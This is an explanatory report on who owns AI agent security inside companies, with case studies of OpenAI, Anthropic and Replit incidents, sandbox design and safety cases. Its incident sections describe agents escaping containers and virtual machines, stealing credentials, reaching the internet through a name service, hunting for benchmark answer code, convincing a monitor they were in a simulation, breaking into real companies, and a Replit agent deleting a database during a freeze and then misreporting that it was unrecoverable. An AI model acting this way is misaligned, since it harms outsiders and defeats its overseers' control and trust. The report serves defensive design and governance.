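A task can also become flawed without any mistake by its writer. OpenAI reports that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every training problem can be solved as intended. Reviewing only the task's text won't reveal these defects, so the infrastructure team has to own part of task quality, and it may not know that it does.

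Similarly, when someone writes "you have no internet access" in a prompt, only the people who run the network can check whether it's true, and they have little reason to read prompts. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the made-up target also had the same name as a real website. Checking a fictional name against the real internet takes a minute, but it isn't clearly the job of any of the three teams.

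Ambiguous alerts are the hardest gap to close by naming an owner. OpenAI's on-call staff correctly identified the source of the 27 June alert, but interpreting it required knowing both whether the traffic was dangerous and whether the model was supposed to produce it. A related duty is to notify outsiders harmed by an agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Goli reports that the access occurred on 18 June and that the responsible agency heard of it on 10 September, 84 days later. That interval includes both the time taken to notice the access and the time taken to report it, so it doesn't show which was slow.

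### The deleted database at SaaStr

Similar gaps can open at a company that has never trained a model. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from written instructions. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the application's production database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that the deletion couldn't be undone, which turned out to be false, and Lemkin recovered the data.

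The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. Nothing in the software stopped the agent from ignoring it, because the agent had the same access to the live data as to the application. Lemkin seems to have assumed that the platform would enforce the freeze, or at least keep development separate from production, while Replit had left that separation to its customers. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, as well as a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

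Most of what the public knows comes from posts by the two men, which no outside investigation has checked. SaaStr also had no machine-learning, infrastructure and security teams that could misunderstand one another. The boundary was between a customer and a supplier, and many companies that buy agents are probably in the same position. Their threat models need a column for the supplier, and somebody has to ask the supplier which risks it thinks it owns.

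### What interviews and surveys have found

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) described this division of work before agents were common. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people who built machine-learning systems and people who secured them at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to protect these systems. Some expected the popular machine-learning libraries to be secure already, and organisations that rented machine learning from a supplier expected the supplier to secure it. Responsibility passed to whoever had made the component, much as it later did from SaaStr to Replit.

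Nadia Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022). They focused on data scientists and software engineers, not security staff. Problems mostly arose when the teams agreed on requirements, exchanged training data, or fitted a finished model into a product. The study is some of the better evidence for Leveson's claim in machine learning, although the researchers set out to study collaboration and so were bound to find problems with it.

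For *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023), Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why companies so rarely defended models against manipulation. The participants had little training or encouragement from their employers, and found it hard to judge their own risk. Their organisations also rewarded other goals, so a training course may not be enough, since a data scientist who understands the risk may still have no time to deal with it.

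All three studies are partly dated because the systems they covered mostly sorted, ranked or predicted things, and the attacker people feared was a person. In 2023, a data scientist could treat security as someone else's field without leaving a system able to move through the company's network on its own.

Newer evidence is thinner, partly because companies that sell security products run many of the surveys about agents. The consultancy McKinsey also has a commercial interest, but a more general one. Its *The state of AI* (March 2025) reports a survey of 1,491 people carried out in July 2024. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said that the chief executive oversaw its governance and 17% said that the board did. On average, two leaders shared the job, which may be sensible but creates an overlap in responsibility. The survey asked about AI in general, so it can't show who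 owns an agent's credentials.

Jen Waltz, the security consultant who blamed the environment around OpenAI's sandbox, told TechTarget that companies had decided to adopt AI "without most security teams in the room", but she gave no figures.

### Four arrangements and what they cost

The easiest remedy is a responsibility chart. It lists tasks down one side and people along the top, and marks who does each task, who answers for it, who must give advice and who only needs to know. Only one person or team may answer for each task. The booking company could fill one in within an afternoon and see that nobody answers for the quality of code reviews.

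Goli suggests dividing responsibility for agents within a company. Identity specialists would establish which agent is acting, a risk owner would decide what it may do, the platform team would enforce that decision, and security operations would keep the record. This is a sensible start, but none of the four trains the model or writes its tasks. At OpenAI in July, this split would have assigned owners to the shared credential and the package server, but not to the impossible tasks.

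A chart also covers only the tasks people thought to include. In April 2026, it would have seemed strange to propose a row for stopping agents from leaving messages in the package server. A chart can also become wrong without anyone noticing when people change jobs. This is worse than an empty cell because everyone still believes the risk has an owner.

The Cloud Security Alliance's advice after the Hugging Face breach, as TechTarget reports it, sorts tasks into those for now, for this month and for this quarter. It puts confirming that teams can shut down risky activity in the first group and naming someone to respond when an AI system misbehaves in the last. This order seems wrong, because a company can hardly confirm that it can stop an agent until it knows who would do it.

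A second arrangement is to place security engineers inside research teams. There they hear about odd model behaviour over lunch, long before anyone writes it up, and can recognise which oddities matter to an attacker. An engineer in the right team in May 2026 might have understood the first messages on OpenAI's package server. But security engineers are scarce, and one who sits with researchers for a year may come to share their deadlines and their view of what counts as normal. The engineer also answers to two managers, so the company has to decide whose instructions to follow when a run looks dangerous.

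Giving one platform team responsibility for the sandboxes, network rules, mirror and credentials removes several boundaries between teams. This is probably the best option for the booking company, since the two hidden paths in its diagrams existed because different people knew different parts of the same route. The drawback is that every researcher who wants a new tool has to wait for the same few engineers.

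A shared platform concentrates risk. OpenAI ran training and evaluation on a common container service, and a weakness in one package server exposed many workloads. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections that people had thought were independent. A platform team also still depends on researchers to tell it what the agents will be asked to do, so a shared platform shifts the boundary between the teams' responsibilities but doesn't remove it.

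The fourth arrangement is a board with members from several departments that must approve risky work. OpenAI has long had something close to this in its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices. Such a board works well for scheduled, documented decisions, such as releases, but poorly for small changes that nobody thinks worth submitting, such as a change to a test's network settings.

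None of the four options comes with a controlled comparison, so the choice depends on which gap an organisation has. A platform team suits shared services and shared credentials, which have too few owners. Task quality and evaluation environments have several partial owners and need an agreed procedure in which each owner confirms its part. Ambiguous alerts need people from two teams to examine them together, whichever team is formally responsible.

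Fixing ownership after an incident is more disruptive than settling it beforehand. OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. As of 18 August, a significant number of those involving Astra, its next major model, had still not resumed. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

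OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. If a research team's runs occupy 1,000 processors, the monitors need about 200 more. The security team benefits, the infrastructure team supplies the machines and the researchers lose capacity. A company that hasn't decided which team's budget covers the monitors will argue about it at every run.

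### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers

Anthropic tried something more drastic than any of the four. In early April 2026 its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, and this effort took priority over all other work, including research, when necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its protection. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing access controls and monitoring had not been built to handle.

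About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also moved from model training to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped most work on new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met theirs by early summer.

Exit criteria are a clever answer to the problem that Mink and colleagues described, in which security work usually competes with a team's real goals and loses. With exit criteria, the quickest way for a team to get back to those goals was to finish the security work. As a result of the effort, Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it, internal services have to verify one another's identity, and fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to model weights or customer data.

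Yet Anthropic writes that this work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". The most likely explanation is that criteria were set team by team, so they covered only what some team already regarded as its own, and an evaluation on an outside company's machines may not have been on any team's list. (Outside evaluators have their own duties, which are discussed with the pre-run checks.) Anthropic doesn't give this explanation, and a simpler one is that the programme may have prioritised weights and customer data because losing them looked worse.

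Either way, the case suggests that effort alone does not close gaps. Anthropic had money, skilled people, a clear order from its leadership and several months. Listing every place where its models ran and who was responsible for each would have been a much smaller task, and it might have exposed the omission. But it would not have fixed the clusters, so it could not have replaced the larger effort.

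### Documents that require an owner

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, agree to define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the organisation and to give those people adequate resources (Commitment 8). Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for the risk of harm on a very large scale, and the chapter applies to the most capable models, which could cause such harm. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

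The commitment separates four kinds of responsibility. Some people oversee how the company manages the risks, and others own the risks and manage them, including the response to serious incidents. A third group supports and monitors that work. A fourth provides assurance, which means it independently checks whether the arrangements are adequate. The separation stops a company from counting the person who runs a control as the person who checks it.

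But the Code covers broad risks such as large-scale cyberattack or loss of control over a model, so a company could name an executive for each and still have no owner for its package server. The Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market, so a research model kept inside the company may fall outside them and outside much of OpenAI's framework.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more practical guidance. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which are selections from its catalogue of security controls adapted to five uses of AI. Two of those uses are single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on how to secure agents. Neither the proposal nor the request imposes requirements on private companies.

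The catalogue helps with ownership because many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to complete, including some for the official or role in charge. An organisation that adopts an overlay in good faith therefore has to name an owner for specific controls, such as account management, which is closer to the level at which the 2026 gaps occurred. Completing the blanks is tedious, however, and a busy company may write "security team" in all of them.

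### Safety cases as an approval step

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks.

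The format could expose risks that have no owner, because each part of an argument needs evidence from someone. Suppose a company claims that agents in a training run can't harm outsiders. That claim might rest on three others: the tasks can be solved or abandoned honestly, no path leads from the sandbox to the internet, and someone would notice an escape in time to stop it. The machine-learning team has the evidence for the first, and the infrastructure team has most of the evidence for the second. The third needs evidence from both the security team and the people who understand the model. If nobody can supply the evidence for one of these claims, the company sees the gap before the run starts.

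OpenAI's technical guidelines also involve work by the same teams. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include cleaning up training data with agents and manual checks, and attacking every service that a model could touch during training, such as an internet cache, to find weaknesses. They also include keeping agent transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. Under the guideline on services, someone would have been responsible for testing OpenAI's package server.

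The proposal also assigns responsibility to specific roles. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes a review by several senior managers, each of whom can veto the run. They include a head of research or vice president, the chief scientist and a head of safety (the Chinese title could equally mean head of security). The research leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring other models. That would help close the gap around models that never reach the public.

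Tying the case to performance reviews puts responsibility on the people who most want the run to go ahead, and the vetoes are meant to balance this. The design is reasonable, but when several people can veto the same run, their responsibilities overlap in Leveson's sense, and each can assume that another has read the pages on network isolation. A company could reduce this danger by making each reviewer sign for a named part of the argument. IT之家's list, which isn't complete, includes nobody from infrastructure. OpenAI's August report also leaves infrastructure out of its examples of specialists a response may need, which are alignment, safety, security and post-training staff. Yet infrastructure engineers probably rebuilt the package server in July.

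OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. A safety case can cover only dangers that its writers have imagined, so in April 2026 a good one might have described the package server as a safeguard.

The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of models by employees or customers. Employees' use carries its own risks. In a separate case, OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after incidents, and turned the failures into new tests.

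By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but does not say who chooses which ones.

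## Building an environment that contains agents

A safety case for an agent run usually claims that the agent can't reach anything outside its environment. That claim depends on the sandbox around the agent's code, the network rules, the supporting services, the credentials and the sensors. OpenAI had some version of each in July 2026, and it had tested and validated the sandbox, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got out through the package service, which the sandbox had permission to use.

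### Separating code from its host

A container shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the machine. A flaw in the kernel can therefore give an agent control of the host and everything running on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel and reaches the hardware through a hypervisor, which usually exposes much less to attack. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, which matters to a team that opens thousands of sandboxes a day. Lightweight virtual machines, or microVMs, reduce both memory use and startup time by leaving out most of the usual virtual hardware.

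Containers failed to confine agents at OpenAI more than once in July. On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandbox. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape the container that held the package server and take over the machine beneath it. They then moved through the connected cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. Because that container held a service, strictly isolating only the agents' own code would not have been enough. On 20 July, as an emergency measure, OpenAI required every workload in its research container service to run in a microVM.

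Virtual machines can also fail to contain agents. OpenAI later used teams of agents to red-team its environment. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to communicate through processor hardware. OpenAI fixed and disclosed flaws in several virtual machine products and added monitoring checks for collaboration between agents. An organisation that needs a stronger guarantee could run agents on separate physical machines, but few could afford that for every run.

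An agent can also do damage without leaving its sandbox if trusted software outside acts on its output. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, wrote in a column for SC Media that his researchers had presented seven case studies of this kind of sandbox escape, all involving popular coding tools. He argues that the security boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. Karliner has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the booking company's build server has the same weakness because it runs whatever tests the agent writes. OpenAI now applies its stronger isolation rules to software that a model's output could compromise.

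### Network rules and supporting services

Network rules at the sandbox control where an agent can send traffic. A second set at the cluster covers all traffic from the host machines. The cluster's rules matter most when an agent has taken over its host and can rewrite the sandbox's rules, so they have to be kept where neither the host nor the agent can change them. In July, agents with administrator rights over an OpenAI cluster created public entry points in the company's cloud account, potentially exposing some internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

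Anthropic's clusters now block outbound traffic by default, which makes configuration mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to allow a connection that a colleague's job needs, the job fails and the colleague complains. If traffic were allowed by default, forgetting to block a connection would leave it open without causing a failure that anyone would report.

Even strict network rules allow some traffic, most of it to supporting services. These services give agents packages, stored web pages or the network addresses of other machines, so fewer sandboxes need their own connection. An agent that takes over a supporting service usually gains permissions it didn't have. One safer design gives each run its own read-only copy of the service, with no outside connection, and deletes the copy along with the sandbox. An agent that took over its copy would gain very little, but the infrastructure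 team would need more storage and would have to keep the copies up to date.

### Credentials and sensors

A credential that works for only one run limits what an agent can do and shows which run took each action. Karliner recommends limiting each credential to the task and, where possible, to a period of time. In his example, an agent that reconciles invoices may read financial records and propose corrections, but should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details. Access controls have to enforce this restriction because a prompt can't.

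Credentials stop restricting an agent once it controls the system that issues them. On 9 July, OpenAI's rebuilt package server issued year-long tokens to agents that had not identified themselves. The agents tried and failed to turn these into administrator rights, so the limited permissions did some good. But on 13 July, agents stole the key the server used to sign its credentials, so they could make new ones at will. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

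Credentials are safest when the agent never holds them. Anthropic tells external evaluators to allow a hacking test only one outside connection, to the model itself, and to keep the keys for that connection out of the environment. For example, software outside the sandbox can add the key to each request.

Sensors on hosts record events such as a program gaining administrator rights, and sensors on networks record connections. They can help people stop an agent sooner, but don't stop it themselves. An agent that controls a machine may be able to disable the sensor on it, so a network sensor elsewhere provides a second record. OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception. A typical one is a fake credential with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is a warning. The company is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether the controls still work.

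### Who builds, approves and tests each layer

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a full list of which team is responsible for each layer. In the division below, the team that builds a layer neither approves nor tests it.

| Layer | Builds | Approves | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Infrastructure | Security | Machine learning, with an agent told to look for a way out |
| Network rules at the sandbox | Infrastructure | Security | Machine learning, with the same agent |
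| Network rules at the cluster | Security | Infrastructure | Machine learning, starting from a host that the agent is assumed to control |
| Supporting services | Infrastructure | Security, once machine learning has listed what the tasks need | Security, by attacking each service |
| Credentials | Infrastructure | Security | Security, by trying a finished run's credential |
| Sensors | Security | Infrastructure, which checks the load on its machines | Machine learning, by staging a harmless violation |

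The machine-learning team does much of the testing because it can run the agents. Security staff should supervise any test in which an agent tries to escape. A small company may not have enough people to follow the rule everywhere. The cluster's network rules are a good place to start, since they are often the last barrier between an agent and the internet.

### Why two controls can fail together

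Suppose an agent has to get past two controls, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, both controls fail on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about once in 27 years.

Controls are seldom fully independent. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which divides a control's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables the other control too. If *p* is the probability that one control fails and *β* is the share of its failures with a common cause, then:

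*P*(both fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the result is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, about eleven times the figure for independent failures, or roughly once in two and a half years. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real sandbox.

Nearly all of the total comes from the first term, so adding a third control with the same shared weakness lowers the total by only 7%, to 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.0010. Keeping two controls and halving *β* instead lowers it by 45%, to about 0.0006. On these figures, a team with two decent controls should look for weaknesses they share before adding a third.

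The model suits equipment that breaks by chance. Agents search for weaknesses, and in July they shared what they found with one another, so a flaw that might otherwise do no harm for years could be exploited within hours. The real risk may therefore be much higher than the model's estimate. A team also can't work out its *β* from the model.

OpenAI's package server shows how a shared service can become a common cause of failure. An agent that controlled the server could get past network restrictions that looked separate. The server also supplied container images, the templates from which new containers start, and one agent replaced a trusted image in the server's cache with its own. The agent would have controlled any evaluation container started from that image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used it.

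A common cause can also be software that several products share. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The affected software includes Node.js and Bun, which run programs, and Envoy, which relays network traffic. An organisation that ran an agent's tools on Node.js and filtered its traffic with Envoy would have had the same weakness in two layers. A fix had been in Brotli's source code since February, before anyone knew the fault was a security problem, but no new version had come out.

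People and accounts can be common causes too. If one engineer at the booking company sets both the sandbox's rules and the cluster's rules from the same administrator account, one mistake or stolen password defeats both. Giving the two sets to different teams, as in the table, removes that cause. However, a legitimate change then needs two people, and each may assume the other has checked it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

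OpenAI's technical report lists its security measures under "Changes made", but many of the sentences there describe unfinished work, such as access that the company "is narrowing or removing". Anthropic's post of 31 August is clearer about which work is finished. The table gives each company's latest published status for the main changes.

| Company | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Remove the package server from the research container service | Complete by August |
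| OpenAI | Run untrusted model code in virtual machines | Required since July; some workloads were still waiting for upgrades in August |
| OpenAI | Isolate high-risk work at both the sandbox and the cluster | In place in August, by OpenAI's account; a gap appeared in September |
| OpenAI | Train frontier models without live internet access | In force by October |
| OpenAI | Isolate, restrict or replace other shared services | Under way in August |
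| OpenAI | Add host sensors and tripwires | Under way in August |
| Anthropic | Block outbound traffic from clusters by default | Complete |
| Anthropic | Reduce the number of accounts with standing access | Listed as a result, without figures |
| Anthropic | Make internal services verify each other's identity | Complete |
| Anthropic | Move high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation | Complete |
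| Anthropic | Repair misconfigured evaluation sandboxes | Under way in August |
| Anthropic | Stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection | Under way in August |

OpenAI began its repairs on 20 July by denying all outbound network access to workloads in its research container service. It gave priority to safety and alignment research when it began moving work to the new environments. By late August, high-risk workloads were allowed no direct or indirect route to the internet and could use only a service that supplied stored pages. Researchers doing other work could apply to fetch live pages through the same service.

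Anthropic's two changes limit how far an agent could go after escaping. The first reduces the number of accounts with standing access, which can always open a system whether or not their owners need to that day. This leaves an agent fewer useful credentials to steal. The second makes services verify each other, so an agent gains little just by being on the internal network. An agent could still succeed with a stolen identity, so the two changes work best together.

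Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier, software that detects escape attempts.

Almost all of this relies on the companies' own reports. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the July incident, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

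### The September 2026 incident

By September, OpenAI was using a stored copy of the web instead of live pages for frontier training. An agent got past that restriction on 20 September, so the incident is a useful test of the rebuilt design.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on an agent that had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. The agent's search tool returned unrelated results, and its requests to other search engines failed. It then guessed which benchmark the task came from, found the benchmark's questions and scoring code in a stored copy of the web, and searched them for the answer. When that didn't work, it began testing the network.

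A web proxy, which relays permitted traffic, blocked the agent's direct attempt to reach a public chatbot. But the environment's domain name service, which looks up the network addresses of websites, could still reach the public internet, and the agent used it to exchange messages with the chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France succeeded, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen included clues from the task, and the other four asked for ways to get wider access.

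OpenAI had said in August that it designed its network controls so that no single compromise would give access to the internet. On this route, one badly configured service was enough. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and says that either would have prevented the access, which implies that neither was there before. It has also restricted the name service to an approved list. OpenAI hasn't said who was responsible for the service. In many organisations the infrastructure team runs it as a routine utility while the security team concentrates on web traffic, so this may have been another boundary for which no team was fully responsible.

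This time the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, much faster than in July, when more than eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to a response. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. A person stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

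The safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, so the two safeguards were independent enough for one to catch the other's failure. The agent did this even though the training reward already penalised it. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

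OpenAI also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it looked for further gaps. Red-teaming agents with access to code and configuration details attacked isolated copies of the company's infrastructure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The agents found unknown flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

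After making repairs, OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's claim that its tests found no route to the internet that was both easy to use and possible to hide from its monitoring. That claim is narrow, since it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy ones that would set off an alert. OpenAI has also reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and made it part of its safety cases, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This should help, because the July and September gaps were both in services that people had treated as background infrastructure.

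### Packages, live pages and broken tools

An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that nearly every post they made drew five to ten comments asking AI companies to just disconnect their models. The engineer answered that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. They still considered the problem tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a news report by Lowyat.NET.

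Air-gapping means physically separating a data centre from outside networks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that a company would have to station its research teams inside its data centres to do this. He doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden if only one company did it. An air gap would also make it harder to update software and monitor runs remotely. It seems best suited to a few very dangerous tests that a small team can run on site.

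OpenAI chose cached access instead. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls the result an "offline world". Agents keep their browsers and other tools but work on an indexed copy of the web. The data centre still has some outside connections that staff need to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI plans to keep this policy until better safeguards justify wider access, though it hasn't said what would count as better. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks earlier, according to the Greek news site InfoCom.

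Caching helps research because every attempt at a task uses the same pages. Its main weakness is that no copy is complete. A missing page looks like a broken tool to an agent and can prompt it to look for another route, as the failed searches did in September. The cache can also contain too much, as when that agent found a benchmark's scoring code there. The infrastructure team can keep the cache running, but only the machine-learning team can judge which pages a task needs and which would give away the answer.

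Case-by-case exceptions give agents live access when a task needs it. Anthropic allows this in outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models only after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This caution is justified, because in a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Exceptions also tend to outlast the work that needed them, so each one should have an owner and an expiry date. The security team should approve each exception for a particular model, because a stronger model may do things with the same access that a weaker one could not.

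For most organisations, cached access is probably the best default. The booking company's agent only fixes bugs, so it can work with approved packages and no web pages. If it needs a package that the mirror doesn't have, it should get a clear message saying so and permission to stop. An engineer can review the missing packages each morning and decide which to import. Some bugs will take a day longer to fix, which matters little unless the bug has stopped customers from making bookings.

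Organisations that train agents to browse have a harder choice, because their agents will eventually work on the real web. A model that has only seen copies of websites might learn to assume that every website is a copy. That would be dangerous, given that Anthropic's models justified harmful actions by claiming that their surroundings were simulated. This is speculation, but the machine-learning team could test it in a closed environment by telling the model in some runs that the pages are copies and in others that they are live, then comparing its behaviour.

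## Checking the environment before a run, including at outside evaluators

A sandbox may not work as designed, so someone has to check it before the agents start. In the first half of 2026, nobody checked carefully enough at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers and had built a set of hacking tests for Anthropic. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection.

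### What Anthropic found

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, and in four of them Claude attacked the same organisation.

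Anthropic considers the four Opus 4.7 runs the most serious. In those runs, the model got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. The package that Mythos 5 published was public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, the two it could reach had noticed nothing.

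The first review also missed an incident. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and relied on AI agents to search its records. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abandon its task.

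According to Anthropic, the first review never scanned those transcripts. The list of runs was incomplete, so more careful reading wouldn't have helped. A register of where each run took place and what network access a test had found there would have made the list much easier to compile.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

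This method is better than the July review because it starts from evidence in the transcripts rather than Anthropic's beliefs about which tests had access. The second stage is its weak point, because Mythos 5 had already persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that Mythos 5's surroundings were simulated, and a Claude reviewer might accept the same argument. The method found all four known incidents again, which is some reassurance but doesn't show how well the reviewer handles unfamiliar ones.

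Transcripts are also an expensive place to look for an open connection. If a reviewer reads *n* of the 141,006 transcripts at random, the chance of including at least one of the six runs is approximately:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *n*/141,006)⁶

A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts would have about a 4% chance of finding the problem, and would need to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance. An engineer could have found it in seconds by trying to open an outside web page from one of the affected machines.

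### How the false statement went unnoticed

The statement about internet access affected the work of the person who wrote the prompt, the people who ran the network and whoever reviewed the transcripts. Each had some reason to believe the test was set up correctly.

Anthropic's prompt described a network that Irregular controlled, and the prompt's author probably had no way to inspect it. The sentence about the network was background information for the model, but it should have been a requirement for the network's operators. It's unclear whether anyone passed it on to them as a requirement.

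An open connection might not have looked like a mistake to an engineer at Irregular. The company's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. To spot the mistake, an engineer with that view would have needed to know that this test was supposed to run without internet access.

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the fault as a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Both accounts may be true, but they call for different checks. Irregular could have found a forgotten setting by testing its own network. If its engineers thought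 the customer wanted internet access, that test would have given the result they expected, and only comparing the result with the prompt would have exposed the conflict.

A reviewer who starts with the prompt can mistake a real company for part of the exercise, as the model did. Hacking tests also involve a lot of behaviour that would look alarming elsewhere. Irregular says the problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often after hundreds of turns. Network logs would have been more useful than the model's reasoning, because a connection to a public address is a violation in a sealed test regardless of that reasoning.

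The booking company could avoid this problem by making someone responsible for testing each factual statement in a prompt. For example, if a prompt includes the claim that the mirror has all approved packages, the infrastructure team has to confirm it before the run. The company should remove any statement that nobody can test.

In one exercise, a fictional company name matched a real domain, which shows why a single check is not enough. Irregular says it normally makes sure an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but its initial review missed this domain, which was not widely known. Someone can also register an unused name after the check. Irregular now plans to review names before each run. A simpler solution is to use web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, although this makes the exercise look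 less realistic.

### The checks that Anthropic now requires

By 31 August Anthropic had resumed outside hacking evaluations under new practices. It asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them itself.

Evaluators need to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. This check would probably have prevented all four incidents, because the agents used a connection that was already open. The check has to cover every route out of the sandbox, since OpenAI's September incident involved a name service that still worked after the web proxy had blocked direct access.

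The model under test should also look for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first analyses the configuration without running anything, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Evaluators have to confirm basic isolation before the test, which could otherwise cause an incident itself.

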